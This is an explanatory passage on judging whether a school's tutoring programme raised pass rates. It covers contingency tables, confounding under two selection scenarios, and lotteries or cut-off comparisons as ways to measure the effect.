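Tutored pupils passed no more often than the others. The 142 passes looked impressive because most pupils passed and most had tutoring, conditions that produce a strong causal illusion in people. Discussing how the school chose pupils for tutoring does not replace comparing the pass rates. Barreiro and colleagues found that people still overestimated a drug's effect when they knew a coin toss had decided who got it.

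But a ΔP of zero doesn't show that the tutoring failed, because ΔP also depends on which pupils received it. The school might have picked struggling pupils, or keen pupils might have volunteered. The table splits the same pupils by practice exam result under each assumption.

| | Tutored pupils who passed | Other pupils who passed |
|---|---|---|
| **School picked strugglers** | | |
| Failed the practice exam | 104 of 160 (65%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
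| Passed the practice exam | 38 of 40 (95%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| **Keen pupils volunteered** | | |
| Failed the practice exam | 30 of 60 (50%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Passed the practice exam | 112 of 140 (80%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| **All pupils, in both cases** | 142 of 200 (71%) | 71 of 100 (71%) |

If the school picked struggling pupils, tutored pupils did 15 points better than others with the same practice result. If keen pupils volunteered, tutored pupils did 15 points worse than such peers, perhaps because tutoring replaced more useful revision. The four totals in the contingency table are identical in both cases, so even a skilled reader of the table could not tell the head teacher which is true.

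Splitting the results this way works only if pupils took the practice exam before the tutoring began. Otherwise the tutoring could have changed the practice results, and comparing pupils with equal results would hide part of its effect. The tutored group must also include pupils who dropped out, since those who stayed may have been the most determined. Even then, the groups could differ in something no exam measures, such as help from parents.

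A lottery would remove all such differences, measured or not, except those due to chance. If more pupils want tutoring than the school can teach, it can draw names and compare the pass rate of everyone who won a place with that of everyone who lost. If it has to give places to the weakest pupils, it can compare those just below the cut-off mark with those just above it. A lottery would need about 280 pupils in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point improvement, so one school might have to combine several years or join with other schools.

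A sound reply to the head teacher could still be short. The adviser would point out that tutored and untutored pupils passed at the same rate, so the 142 passes are not evidence of success. The adviser would then ask how pupils got their places and whether the school has exam results from before the programme, and suggest telling the governors that the effect is still unknown and that the school could measure it by allocating next year's places by lottery.
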